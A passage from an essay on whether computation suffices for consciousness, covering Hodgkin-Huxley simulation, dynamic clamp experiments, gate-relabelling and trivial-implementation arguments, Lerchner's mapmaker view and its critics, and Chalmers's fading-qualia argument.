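The standard values for the squid fibre are a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre and conductances of 120, 36 and 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre for sodium, potassium and leak. The reversal potentials, in the same order, are 50, −77 and −54.4 millivolts. At rest, near −65 millivolts, the rate functions in the textbook chapter give $m = 0.053$, $h = 0.596$ and $n = 0.318$. These values give the following currents.

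| Current | Conductance at rest (mS/cm²) | $V-E$ (mV) | Current (µA/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.0106 | −115 | −1.22 |
| Potassium | 0.367 | 12 | 4.40 |
| Leak | 0.3 | −10.6 | −3.18 |

They add up to zero, so the voltage stays where it is, although ions keep crossing in both directions.

Now suppose an experimenter injects 10 microamperes per square centimetre for a hundredth of a millisecond. The change in voltage is the charge delivered divided by the capacitance:

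$$\Delta V = \frac{I\,\Delta t}{C} = \frac{10\ \mu\text{A/cm}^2 \times 0.01\ \text{ms}}{1\ \mu\text{F/cm}^2} = 0.1\ \text{mV}.$$

The injected current raises the membrane potential from −65 to −64.9 millivolts. This takes 0.1 nanocoulombs per square centimetre, or about the charge of six sodium ions per square micrometre. At −65 millivolts, the inner face of the membrane has an excess of about 4,000 negative charges per square micrometre, and the current cancels about six of them.

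Two of Hodgkin and Huxley's calculations in the textbook chapter allow a check. In one, a fast pulse of 15 nanocoulombs per square centimetre sets off a spike. Dividing that charge by the capacitance gives a rise of 15 millivolts. In the other, a patch that starts 15 millivolts above rest also produces a spike. The pulse here has 1/150 of the first pulse's charge, so it raises the voltage 1/150 as much.

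At −64.9 millivolts the ionic currents no longer cancel exactly. A net current of about 0.07 microamperes per square centimetre flows out, slightly opposing the injected current. The sodium gates begin to respond, and over the next hundredth of a millisecond $m$ goes from 0.05293 to 0.05296. If the injection continues, the model reaches 6 millivolts above rest in fewer than a hundred such steps. By then $m$ is rising quickly, and the sodium current can soon drive the voltage up without the injected current.

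### The same step in a processor

A program that simulates this patch stores $V$, $m$, $h$ and $n$ as numbers at four addresses in memory. At each step the processor copies them into registers, small stores inside the processor. It subtracts 50 from $V$, multiplies the result by $m$ three times, then by $h$ and by 120, and keeps the product as the sodium current. It calculates the potassium and leak currents in the same way, subtracts all three from the injected current, multiplies by 0.01 and adds the result to $V$. This takes twelve multiplications and a few additions and subtractions. The processor then stores the new $V$ at the old address. It also calculates six opening and closing rates and uses them to update $m$, $h$ and $n$.

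So when six charges arrive on each square micrometre of membrane, the corresponding event in the computer is a change in the bit pattern at one address. In the usual 64-bit format, the patterns for −65 and −64.9 differ in 25 bits. A jump from −65 to −32.5, which would take a real fibre far past its threshold, changes only one bit. The chip moves charge when it stores a number, but the amount has no fixed relation to the charge on the membrane.

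The patterns also depend on a convention. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley measured voltage from the resting level and counted a rise as negative, so in their notation the same step goes from 0 to −0.1. A program using their notation would store different bits at every step but still simulate the same membrane.

The cell and the computer share the order of their states and the way each state depends on the last. In both, the next voltage depends on the present voltage, the gates and the injected current, and the gates depend on the voltage. This dependence also holds for values that did not occur. If $m$ had been ten times larger, the sodium current would have been a thousand times larger, and the voltage would have risen by about 12 millivolts in the same step instead of 0.1. That is true of the membrane, as far as the model is accurate, and of the program, because the processor multiplies by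 whatever value of $m$ is stored.

The ions and their gradients are missing from the computer. The program represents the sodium gradient as the constant 50, which never changes however often the simulated fibre fires. A living fibre gains a little sodium with every spike, and its gradient would eventually run down without pumps, which need fuel.

A simulation's timing also differs from a cell's. Hodgkin and Huxley needed three weeks with a hand-operated calculator to solve their equations for events that last a few milliseconds in a nerve. A modern computer takes milliseconds, and a programmer can stop the calculation halfway through a spike and resume it a week later without changing the results. Nobody can pause a membrane this way, because the extra charge begins to leak off once the injected current stops.

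In the membrane, the three currents flow at the same time, and the gates move while they flow. The processor calculates the currents one after another, and the programmer can put either sodium or potassium first without changing the new voltage, except perhaps by a rounding error. The order of calculation within a step therefore has no counterpart in the cell. An ordinary processor can simulate a whole network this way, one neuron after another. Whether such a machine has the network's causal structure is a question about the computer as a whole.

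A computational functionalist can dismiss all these differences as matters of substrate, provided the program models the brain at the right level of detail and the computer really implements it. A biological naturalist thinks any of them might be the one that matters for consciousness. Describing the step more precisely won't settle the dispute, because the two can agree on every detail of it.

### A calculated channel in a living cell

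Physiologists can make a modelled channel act on a real neuron using a technique called the dynamic clamp. An electrode measures the neuron's voltage and sends it to a computer. The computer calculates the current that the modelled channel would pass at that voltage, and an amplifier injects this current into the cell. The injection changes the voltage, the computer reads the new value, and the cycle repeats thousands of times a second.

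In *Dynamic clamp*, Prinz and Cudmore (2011) trace the method to two fields whose researchers paid little attention to each other's work. In 1990 heart physiologists used a simple circuit to couple two separate heart cells as if a natural junction joined them. In 1992 neuroscientists made an artificial synapse by squirting real neurotransmitter onto one cell whenever the voltage of another rose. Sharp, O'Neil and colleagues (1993) had a computer calculate the current instead, so the receiving cell got the electrical effect of a synapse without any transmitter. Robinson and Kawai (1993) independently developed a similar system that updated the injected current within 60 microseconds.

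In one of the first tests, Sharp and colleagues imitated GABA in a neuron from a crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of cells that controls the stomach. *The dynamic clamp comes of age* (Prinz, Abbott and Marder, 2004) reproduces the recordings. When the experimenters added GABA to the bath for 30 seconds, the voltage fell from −46 millivolts, and small test pulses of current had less effect because the open channels let some of the charge escape. When the computer imitated a GABA conductance with a reversal potential of −75 millivolts, the voltage again fell and the test pulses had less effect.

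The computer has to keep reading the voltage because the current through open channels changes with it. A 10-nanosiemens conductance with that reversal potential passes 290 picoamperes when the cell is at −46 millivolts, 150 at −60 and none at −75. A constant injected current could have lowered the voltage, but it would not have imitated the open channels.

Other experiments blocked a cell's own channels and replaced their currents with calculated ones. When a neuron called R20 in the sea slug *Aplysia* fires repeatedly, its spikes normally grow wider. Prinz and colleagues describe an experiment in which drugs blocked two types of potassium channel in this neuron, and the spikes were wide from the start and stayed the same width. When a computer supplied the two missing currents, the widening returned. In a different cell, without the drugs, the computer subtracted the same two currents,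 which partly reproduced the effect of the block.

Sodium channels are a more dramatic case, because most neurons cannot fire without them. *Resurgent Na+ Current Offers Noise Modulation in Bursting Neurons* reports an experiment on sensory neurons that fire in bursts. The experimenters stopped the spikes with tetrodotoxin, a pufferfish poison that blocks sodium channels. When they injected a calculated sodium current and adjusted its strength, the neurons fired bursts again with the poison still present.

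The same method can connect cells. Sharp and colleagues used calculated synapses to make two crab neurons that had no natural connection inhibit each other. *Blue plaque review series* describes later work in which they also gave each cell a calculated current that switches on when the cell's voltage is low. With both additions, the pair became an oscillator. In this kind of circuit, one cell fires and silences the other until the silenced cell recovers and fires in turn.

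A circuit can even combine living and simulated neurons. Prinz and colleagues describe an experiment that connected a living cell from the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, to two artificial cells. One was an electronic circuit that stood in for a cell in the eye and excited the living cell. The other was a digital model of an inhibitory neuron. The living cell excited the digital one, which inhibited it in return, and together the three produced rhythmic bursts like those in the thalamus during sleep. By changing the strength of the calculated inhibition, the experimenters changed how closely the living cell's spikes followed the signals from the artificial eye cell.

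The computer has to finish each cycle before the cell has changed much, a constraint that doesn't apply inside a simulation. Prinz and colleagues warned that an ordinary Windows computer might interrupt the calculation for another task, and that at its usual speed of 2,000 to 20,000 updates a second it could imitate fast sodium currents only crudely. The equipment in the 2026 study of mouse hormone neurons completes a cycle in about 21 microseconds.

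### What the injected current does not bring

The dynamic clamp acts only near the tip of the electrode, which is usually in the cell body, so it can only approximate a channel far out on a branch. A more important limit for the question of consciousness is that the wrong ions carry the injected current. When the computer imitates a calcium channel, the amplifier pushes charge through a glass pipette full of potassium salts, and no calcium enters the cell.

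Kettlewell, Saxena and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic clamping human and rabbit atrial calcium current*, measured the difference in heart muscle cells. In these cells, an inward calcium current keeps the voltage high for a while after each spike begins, which gives the spike a plateau. The calcium also triggers the release of more calcium from stores inside the cell. When the drug nifedipine blocked about two thirds of the calcium current in rabbit cells, much of the plateau disappeared and the rise in calcium inside the cell became much smaller. Kettlewell and colleagues then injected a calculated calcium current, updating it every 50 microseconds. The plateau came back, but the calcium rise stayed as small as it had been with the drug alone.

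They also tried the reverse. Without the drug, they used the computer to cancel the calcium current electrically while calcium still entered through the cell's own channels. The plateau shrank, but the calcium rise did not change. Together, the two experiments separate the effects of the current from those of the calcium that normally carries it.

But the calcium also affected the voltage, a little later than the current did and by another route. When Kettlewell and colleagues cancelled only the current, the last part of the spike lasted longer than it did with the drug. Their computer models suggested that this was due to a protein that removes calcium from the cell in exchange for sodium, which brings in net positive charge. A model that treats the channel only as a source of current gets the first part of the spike right but misses this effect.

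Kettlewell and colleagues mention experiments in which the computer also modelled the calcium inside the cell and let it influence the injected current. This matches the cell's organisation more closely, at a finer grain, but it still puts no calcium into the cell. In a nerve ending, calcium makes the vesicles release their transmitter, so without it the next cell would receive no signal even if the voltage were right.

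A similar problem arises with the pumps that maintain the gradients. In *Bursting Dynamics Based on the Persistent Na+ and Na+/K+ Pump Currents* (2023), a computer adds a modelled pump current to leech neurons. A real pump produces a current because it moves three sodium ions out of the cell for every two potassium ions it brings in. The computer can inject a current of the right size and direction without exchanging those ions. Channel proteins also take part in chemical signalling inside the cell, and Prinz and Cudmore point out that the dynamic clamp does not mimic this either. Physiologists sometimes see these omissions as an advantage, because they can then find out which of a channel's effects are purely electrical.

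### Electrical work and experience

These experiments show that a modelled channel can do a real channel's electrical work once an electrode connects it to a membrane. A calculated current made a poisoned neuron fire, though the program did not do this by itself. In Harnad's thermostat example, a computer can replace the part that controls when to heat but not the furnace. Similarly, in the dynamic clamp, the computer replaces the part of the channel that determines how much current flows at each voltage. The amplifier supplies the current, and the cell supplies the membrane, the gradients and all the other channels.

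A simulation of a whole brain calculates the same currents, but it has no amplifier or membrane to send them to, so it uses them to update other numbers. The success of the dynamic clamp is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that such a simulation has everything that matters in a brain.

The experiments fit both a functionalist and a sceptical interpretation. A functionalist can point out that the rest of the neuron responds to a calculated sodium current much as it responds to a real one, so what matters about the channel seems to be its effect on the voltage. A sceptic can reply that the clamp puts real charge on a real membrane, so it replaces the source of the physical activity but keeps the activity. The sceptic can add that the clamp leaves out calcium and chemical signals, which may also matter.

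For most properties of a cell, researchers could use the clamp to decide between them. To find out whether the plateau of a heart cell's spike depends on calcium or only on current, Kettlewell and colleagues supplied the current without the calcium and looked at the plateau. The same test for experience would require observing whether the experience was still there. The voltage cannot show this, because the dispute is over whether the right voltages are enough. A person's reports would not help either, just as they would not with Harnad's program, which reproduces all of a person's behaviour. If the injected currents kept every spike the same, the reports would stay the same whether or not the experiences had changed.

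## One set of voltages, two computations: is computation physically real?

A processor that simulates a neuron does its arithmetic with logic gates, small circuits that take in voltages and put out a voltage. Suppose a gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts, and its output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. Engineers usually let 5 volts stand for 1 and 0 volts for 0. This makes it an AND gate, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. But they could let 5 volts stand for 0 and 0 volts for 1. The same gate would then be an OR gate, because its output would be 1 when at least one input is 1.

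| Input voltages | Output voltage | 5 V read as 1 | 5 V read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 1 = 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 0 OR 1 = 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 OR 0 = 0 |

Every gate has a second reading of this kind. If a gate computes the function $f(x,y)$ when 5 volts means 1, then when 5 volts means 0 it computes

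$$f^*(x,y) = 1 - f(1-x,\,1-y).$$

For AND, $f(x,y) = xy$, so $f^*(x,y) = 1-(1-x)(1-y) = x+y-xy$. This is 1 unless $x$ and $y$ are both 0, which is OR.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use this gate to argue that what a system computes always depends on an observer's choice of mapping. They conclude that computation cannot be what makes a system conscious.

Suppose a chip that is meant to run a neuron model stores a membrane potential of −65 millivolts as a row of 64 high and low voltages, and the program's next step replaces it with −64.9. Someone who swaps the meanings of high and low but keeps the usual number format will read 0.06201 and then 0.06206. The program's instructions are also rows of high and low voltages, so the swap changes their meaning too. If a mind existed only because the chip was running the neuron model, and the chip ran the model only under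 one reading, the mind would seem to depend on how someone chose to label the voltages, whereas a headache does not depend on how anyone labels the voltages in the sufferer's brain.

### Putnam's stone and Searle's wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam helped found computational functionalism in the 1960s, but in 1988 he argued against it, claiming that almost any object can count as running almost any program. His argument concerns finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. An input-free automaton goes through its states without receiving anything from outside.

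A very crude model of a neuron is an input-free automaton that goes from rest to spike, from spike to recovery, and from recovery back to rest. Suppose a stone is lying in the sun, and its complete physical states at six successive minutes are $p_1$ to $p_6$. The stone warms up and loses a few grains, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. If "rest" means $p_1$ or $p_4$, "spike" means $p_2$ or $p_5$, and "recovery" means $p_3$ or $p_6$, then the stone goes from rest to spike to recovery twice, following the automaton's rules. The same method works for an input-free automaton with a million states, provided the stone's states are divided finely enough.

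According to Chalmers, Searle similarly claimed that, under a suitable interpretation, his wall was running the word-processing program WordStar.

Bishop has turned Putnam's argument into a case against conscious computers, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". If performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, and every object performs every computation for some stretch of time, then stones, clouds and rivers are conscious. Bishop and Nasuto find this absurd, so they reject the assumption that the right computation is enough.

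Chalmers gives up the second. An automaton's table covers what the machine would do from any of its states, including those it never enters. The stone matches the table only along the path it actually took. If a cloud had covered the sun in the fourth minute, the stone would have cooled into a state that had not been matched to any state of the automaton, so the table would have given no next step. Chalmers therefore requires a reliable connection between states: if the system were in a state that counts as "spike", it would go into one that counts as "recovery". Putnam had discussed a different counterfactual, whether the system would still have gone into state B if it had not been in state A.

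Chalmers concedes that Putnam's argument can be repaired for input-free automata. He takes this to show that these automata are too simple to describe minds, because their states have no parts. The states of his combinatorial-state automata do have parts. An automaton of this kind with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, has $10^{1000}$ possible states, and a physical system that implements it must be able to go from each of them to the correct next state. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy this requirement at less than one in $(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}$. He admits that nobody can strictly prove that a wall doesn't satisfy it, since every proton might have an infinitely rich inner structure, but he sees no reason to believe that protons do.

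Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, doubts that anyone can rule out every freak implementation, but thinks they do no harm. Even if some quantum-level states of a rock happened to mirror addition, nobody could use the rock as a calculator, because people cannot detect such states. Nerve cells cannot respond to them either, so a brain could not use them. According to Egan, the grain at which a computation must take place depends on the systems that use its results. Her topic is how scientists explain abilities such as vision, not consciousness, but her test does not require a human interpreter, only that something in the system respond to the supposed result.

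### Why the gate survives this reply

Requiring a system to satisfy counterfactuals rules out the stone example, but it doesn't rule out either reading of the gate. Each row of the gate's voltage table is true even if no one ever applies those inputs. Both readings use all four rows, so by Chalmers's definition the gate implements both AND and OR.

He accepts results like this. He writes that the computer on his desk was running a text editor, a clock program and many smaller computations at once, and that there is no such thing as *the* computation an object performs. He allows that implementation depends on people's interests to this very limited extent. But whether a given system implements a given computation is still an objective matter, and most computations have few implementations. The gate is only an example of one thing computing several things, which falls short of the claim Putnam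 and Searle needed, that everything computes everything.

Does swapping the labels change the causal organisation? It changes nothing physical. It also preserves a pattern: one of the four input combinations produces a different output from the other three. The pattern remains even if someone labels each wire separately, so that 5 volts means 1 on one wire and 0 on the next. The eight ways to label the three wires give eight different functions, but none is "exclusive or", which gives 1 for two of the input combinations and 0 for the other two.

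The same is true of larger circuits. Many chips contain a second kind of gate, whose output is 5 volts when either input is 5 volts. Swapping the labels turns every AND gate into an OR gate and every OR gate into an AND gate, but the chip still has two kinds of gate, connected as before. In the neuron model, the rows of voltages that stood for −65 and −64.9 differ in 25 places under either reading, and each row still depends on the same earlier rows. If consciousness depends on what Chalmers calls causal topology, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, then swapping the labels makes no difference to consciousness.

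A functionalist who gives this answer must hold that only the pattern can matter to whether a simulation is conscious. It cannot matter that a certain number in its memory is −65 rather than 0.06201, or that it performs AND rather than OR. Bishop and Nasuto note that the more complex a system is, the fewer computations fit it consistently, but they insist that what it computes still depends on which voltage counts as true. They are right about the names of the functions, such as AND and OR.

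### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who stresses that he speaks for himself and not for the company, thinks that observers contribute much more than names. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, begins with the usual definition of implementation, in which a mapping $f$ matches a physical state $p$ and its successor $p'$ to a program's abstract state $A$ and its successor $A'$:

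$$f(p) = A \quad\text{and}\quad f(p') = A'.$$

Lerchner then argues that the abstract states are concepts. People form the concept of red by extracting what their many experiences of red share. Software can sort images into groups by similarity, but Lerchner thinks it finds only a dense region in a space of numbers, because it has no experience of red to unite the group. He concludes that because concepts exist only in experiencing minds, the mapping from voltages to concepts does too. He calls the agent who supplies this mapping the "mapmaker" rather than the "observer", which suggests someone who merely looks on.

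Lerchner distinguishes discretisation from alphabetization. Discretisation is physical, since a transistor settles at about 5 volts and stays there despite small disturbances. Alphabetization assigns these stable states to a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, and Lerchner holds that only a mapmaker can do this. When a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, charges move, but the computation does not change because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. He infers that the course of a computation depends entirely on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics of the chip.

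Lerchner also distinguishes two ways a symbol might cause something. Vehicle causality comes from the physical state that carries the symbol, and content causality comes from what the symbol means. When a chip simulates a person in pain, its gates switch because voltages cross thresholds, and they would switch the same way if the symbols meant nothing. He argues that real pain, by contrast, can cause a physical event, such as a person saying "I am in pain", so it must itself be physical.

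Lerchner therefore distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it. Simulating a process means manipulating physical symbols so that they track the relations between concepts, while instantiating it means reproducing the physical dynamics that make it up. A computer can simulate experience, but in his view running a program never instantiates it.

Lerchner concludes that physics gives rise to consciousness, and that conscious beings then form concepts, assign symbols to them and build computers. He thinks functionalists have this order backwards, because they hold that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. In his view, computation cannot explain consciousness because it needs a conscious being to assign its symbols. He thinks this would still be true of a larger program, or of a chip that uses continuous voltages instead of digital ones.

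Lerchner allows that an artificial system might have experiences if it had the right physical dynamics, but those experiences would come from its physical constitution, not its program. In this respect he is closer to Harnad, who also allowed for conscious synthetic devices, than to a strict biological naturalist.

### Weak points in the mapmaker argument

The step from abstract states to concepts is doubtful. Chalmers defines computations without reference to meaning. His example is a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with randomly chosen rules. Its symbols have no sensible interpretation, but a physical device could still implement it. The abstract states only have to differ from one another and follow one another in the right way. An engineer needs the concept of 1 to design an adding circuit, but that concept plays no part in how the finished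 circuit produces its next voltage.

Another explanation of the voltage example is that 2.0 and 2.1 volts can count as the same symbol in a working chip because the next gate responds to both in the same way. If the gate responded differently, the engineer's decision to treat them as the same would make the program fail. Similarly, a squid's nerve fibre needs a rise of about 10 millivolts to fire, so rises of 5.0 and 5.1 millivolts both die away without a spike, whether or not anyone counts them as equal. The example also doesn't show that the computation is independent of the physics, because once someone has fixed the labels, the symbols cannot change unless the voltages do.

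Lerchner would reply that a spike isn't a symbol either until somebody treats it as one. That is consistent, but it means that brains don't compute in their own right any more than chips do. Kirchhoff takes a similar position on brains in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, arguing that scientists can legitimately use computational models to study the nervous system, but that the claim that it literally computes is problematic. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan rejects Kirchhoff's charge that she mistakes features of such models for features of the brain. Even if Kirchhoff is right, a brain and a chip might share a causal organisation that doesn't depend on an interpreter, whether or not anyone calls it computation.

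The distinction between vehicle and content causality does not separate brains from chips either. A sodium channel opens because an electric field moves its charged segments, not because of pain. Lerchner can say that pain is a physical process in the brain and that the opening of channels is part of it, but a functionalist can say the same about the chip and the switching of its gates. Choosing between these views requires knowing which physical processes are experiences.

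The mapmaker's own brain raises a further difficulty, because if every sorting of continuous quantities into distinct states needed a mapmaker, that brain would need another one, and so on. Lerchner avoids this regress by denying that there is an interpreter inside the brain. He says the whole organism sorts its surroundings into distinct states through the constraints of its metabolism, the chemistry that keeps it alive. So he accepts that a physical system can do such sorting without a mapmaker. To deny that a chip can do it too, he has to say what organisms have that chips lack, and his answer is a particular kind of physical and metabolic process. He may be right, but his argument then relies on a substantial part of a theory of consciousness, although he presents it as not needing a complete one.

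### States that belong to the system itself

Kanai and Ma agree that an arbitrary interpretation cannot make a system conscious. They require what they call intrinsic realisation, which means that the system implements the computation and each group of physical states that counts as one state makes a real difference to what the system does. They think implementation alone is not enough because an ingenious observer might find a code that works for all the relevant inputs even though the groups of physical states it uses play no role in the system.

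They call a way of sorting physical states into groups a partition, and set five conditions for a partition to belong to the system:

1. Physical causes inside the system carry it from one group to another.
2. Interventions on the system change its later states, and what one can measure of them, in a regular way.
3. The structure stays the same when someone renames the system's variables.
4. What a group does, and not what it means to somebody, determines which states belong to it.
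5. The present group, together with the input and any intervention, determines the next group.

The fifth condition can be written in symbols. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the group to which the physical state $x$ belongs, and $\Phi(x)$ the state that follows $x$. For the same input and the same intervention,

$$\Pi(x) = \Pi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi(\Phi(x)) = \Pi(\Phi(x')).$$

Sorting the gate's voltages into high and low meets these conditions. If one input is high and an experimenter forces the other from low to high, the output goes from low to high every time. Sorting them into even and odd numbers of millivolts fails, because the output of a real gate wavers by a few millivolts, and whether an input is even or odd does not determine whether the output is even or odd. The stone also fails, because $p_1$ and $p_4$ have nothing in common except that someone called them both "rest".

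The third condition settles the AND/OR case. The claim that the gate computes AND becomes false when the voltages are renamed, so it is not a fact about the gate alone, but it remains true that one combination of inputs produces a different output from the other three. Kanai and Ma can therefore accept both truth tables and still hold that the gate has a structure of its own.

Lerchner describes a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. One person can read the sequence as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as share prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than the others. Ma and Kanai (2026) reply to Lerchner in the companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They agree about the example, but point out that it covers only a single run, and that a mechanism would also behave in certain ways from other starting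 points. The readers' labels don't change the device, so all three must make the same predictions about what will happen if someone changes a voltage halfway through.

This gives Ma and Kanai a test for telling names from structure, which is whether an experiment could show a description to be wrong. A scientist who divides a device into parts may predict that forcing one part to 5 volts will change another, and find that nothing happens. A label can't fail in this way, since no experiment could show that the voltages are really share prices.

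Lerchner anticipated this kind of reply. He writes that as soon as anyone identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state", a mapmaker has already been at work. He could add that choosing which disturbances to test is itself a choice of alphabet. Ma and Kanai respond that this choice, unlike a choice of names, has to fit the results of experiments.

Their reply has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They argue that the system's own behaviour determines the right grain only after someone has decided where the system ends, which quantities to measure and which interventions to allow. Rival rules for finding that grain may also give different answers. This matters for a simulated brain because the chip running it can be described gate by gate or in terms of the neurons in its program. Even if both descriptions are more than labels, that would not show which of them, if either,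 determines whether the chip is conscious.

### Control without an interpreter

Computers also do things that nobody has to interpret. A chip that controls a robot's gripper closes the gripper on a cup whether or not anyone interprets the chip's voltages. If the chip computed only because someone interpreted them, it would be hard to explain why the gripper works just as well when nobody does.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan discusses the philosopher Oron Shagrir's example of a robot arm. Two touch sensors feed a device that moves the arm. In the first set-up, high voltages signal a touch, and the arm moves if either sensor registers one. In the second, low voltages signal a touch, and the arm moves only if both sensors register one. The device has the same causal organisation in both cases, but people would call it an OR gate in the first and an AND gate in the second. Shagrir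 thinks that what the voltages represent determines which gate it is. Egan answers that the difference lies in which voltages reach the device and how it responds to them, and that these causal facts fully determine the computation, whatever the voltages represent.

Lerchner replies to a related objection, that a computer could become conscious if sensors and motors connected it to the world. He accepts that these connections can link a robot's symbols to things outside it. But he argues that sensors only turn physical forces into voltages and then into numbers, which the program manipulates, and motors turn the results back into forces. Similarly, a weather model does not become the atmosphere when it receives live measurements. He calls the belief that sensors and motors could make a computer conscious the transduction fallacy.

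He is right that control does not prove experience, since a thermostat controls a furnace. But the gripper does count against the claim that interpretation determines the course of a computation. Lerchner answers that only the voltages have causal effects. From this he concludes that if running a program on a chip produced experience, the chip's material alone would have to make it capable of consciousness, whatever program it ran. That does not follow, because a chip's silicon stays the same whether it runs a neuron model or a spreadsheet, but the charges in its memory and the gates that switch are different. A functionalist can agree that only physical activity has causal effects and add that programs change the pattern of that activity.

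### Does mechanism remove the observer?

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner's conclusion but say that his main ideas are old. They trace them to Alfred Korzybski's 1933 remark that a map is not the territory, to Searle, and to Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who argued in 1986 that computers have meaning only through the uses people make of them. In an example from Bishop's earlier work, a chess program is connected to a strip of coloured lights, and the same program that beats an opponent in one room is part of an art installation in the next. The program's purpose clearly depends on people, but the order in which the lamps light does not.

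Bishop and Nasuto's main target is mechanistic computationalism, the view that computation is a real property of organised physical mechanisms and not a formal pattern independent of them. Its defenders include Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski. Bishop and Nasuto consider the view an advance because it requires scientists to match their computational models to real parts and causes in the brain. But even an accurate model is a description, and someone has to decide where the mechanism ends, what counts as an input and which physical changes count as steps. Miłkowski appeals to evolution to settle such questions, because natural selection can give a brain mechanism a function without a designer. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and that the same useful mechanism fits several computational descriptions, as the gate does.

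Bishop and Nasuto grant that voltages constrain other voltages, with or without an observer. But one of their two objections to Kanai is that "the right organisation" is a type, which many different systems could share. They hold that types are abstract, so a mapmaker has to say which systems belong to this one. This objection proves too much. "Storm" is also a type, and storms differ in countless details, but a storm can flood a town without anyone classifying it. Bishop and Nasuto's own account also relies on a type. They hold that consciousness depends on a metabolism that keeps producing and repairing the system it belongs to, and many different organisms have such a metabolism, so by their argument it would need a mapmaker too.

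Their second objection is stronger because it does not involve observers. They argue that two systems could have the same causal organisation while only one had a metabolism, and therefore a stake in its own survival. They think consciousness requires this, although like Lerchner they allow that an artificial system might have it. Whether they are right depends on what living cells contribute to experience, and we cannot decide that from the gate example.

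### What each side has to deny

The argument from interpretation can be written in three lines.

1. What a system computes depends on how someone interprets it.
2. Whether a system is conscious does not depend on how anyone interprets it.
3. Therefore, no system is conscious because of what it computes.

Lerchner, Bishop and Nasuto, and Kanai and Ma all accept the second premise. A computational functionalist has to reject the first, at least for the kind of computation that is supposed to matter. They can do so by pointing out that the pattern of voltages in the gate doesn't depend on an interpreter, even though the names "AND" and "OR" do. Someone who uses "computation" only for symbols with a meaning can keep the first premise, but then the conclusion leaves open whether a system could be conscious because of its causal organisation.

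To rule out that possibility, a sceptic must also reject the claim that a system's causal organisation at the right grain settles whether it is conscious. Kanai and Ma assume this claim without trying to prove it. Bishop and Nasuto reject it because of metabolism. Lerchner rejects it because he thinks experience consists in particular physical dynamics, though he does not specify them in detail.

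Functionalists need a reason to believe that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. They can't just point out that the organisation is physically real, because the gate's pattern is real too, and hardly anyone thinks a gate feels anything. Chalmers offers his replacement argument as the reason.

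## Replacing a brain's neurons one at a time

Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a woman's brain with a silicon chip. Sensors on the chip detect the electrical signals and chemicals that would have reached the neuron. The chip calculates how the neuron would have responded, and small devices deliver to the next cells the signals and chemicals that the neuron would have sent. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips don't need to exchange chemicals, so the surgeon removes the devices between them and connects the chips with a wire.

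As the operation goes on, the silicon regions grow, and the sensors and chemical devices remain only where a region borders living cells. If glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also affect its activity, the surgeon replaces them too. In the end no neurons remain, but the chips still receive signals from the woman's eyes and ears and move her muscles. At every stage she behaves as she would have without the surgery.

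Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that her experiences would stay the same as well. He credits earlier versions of the thought experiment to Pylyshyn, Savitt and Cuda, among others. Pylyshyn's version appeared in 1980 as a comment on Searle's Chinese room. He wrote that as chips took over from your brain cells, you would probably "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now" (quoted in Rosa Cao, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, 2022).

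Chalmers argues that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences. The organisation has to match at the level of neurons, or whatever level of detail determines behaviour, and the two systems must be in corresponding states. Otherwise a woman and her sleeping twin might count as having the same organisation, even though their experiences differ.

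Chalmers's claim is about the laws of our world. He accepts that people can coherently imagine a silicon copy without experience, and that such a copy may be logically possible. This is no evidence against his claim, just as being able to imagine a world where Einstein's theory of relativity is false is no evidence against relativity. His argument could also succeed even if experience is something beyond functional organisation that the laws of nature attach to it. He tries to show that anyone who thinks the silicon copy lacks experience has to accept something very implausible, which falls short of a proof.

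### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the painfulness of a headache.

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Replacing the person's neurons one at a time gives a series of systems that leads from the person to Robot, all with the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series experience disappears, either all at once or gradually.
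4. If it disappears all at once, then replacing a single neuron can turn rich experience into none. No other known law of nature has a jump like this, so it is very unlikely.
5. If it disappears gradually, then somewhere in the series there is a conscious, rational person whose experience has faded but who believes that it is as vivid as ever.
6. It is very unlikely that a conscious, rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.
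7. Therefore, Robot is very probably conscious.

Chalmers calls the person in step 5 Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe admires the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache. But the red looks pale pink to him, the crowd sounds like a distant rumble, and the headache is barely a twinge. He has to talk this way because he has the same functional organisation as a person with vivid experiences. If a belief is whatever plays a certain causal role, he also believes what he is saying.

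Experience also fades when people fall asleep, for example, but a drowsy person reacts more slowly and misses things. Joe, by contrast, can still tell apart every shade of red he could before the surgery.

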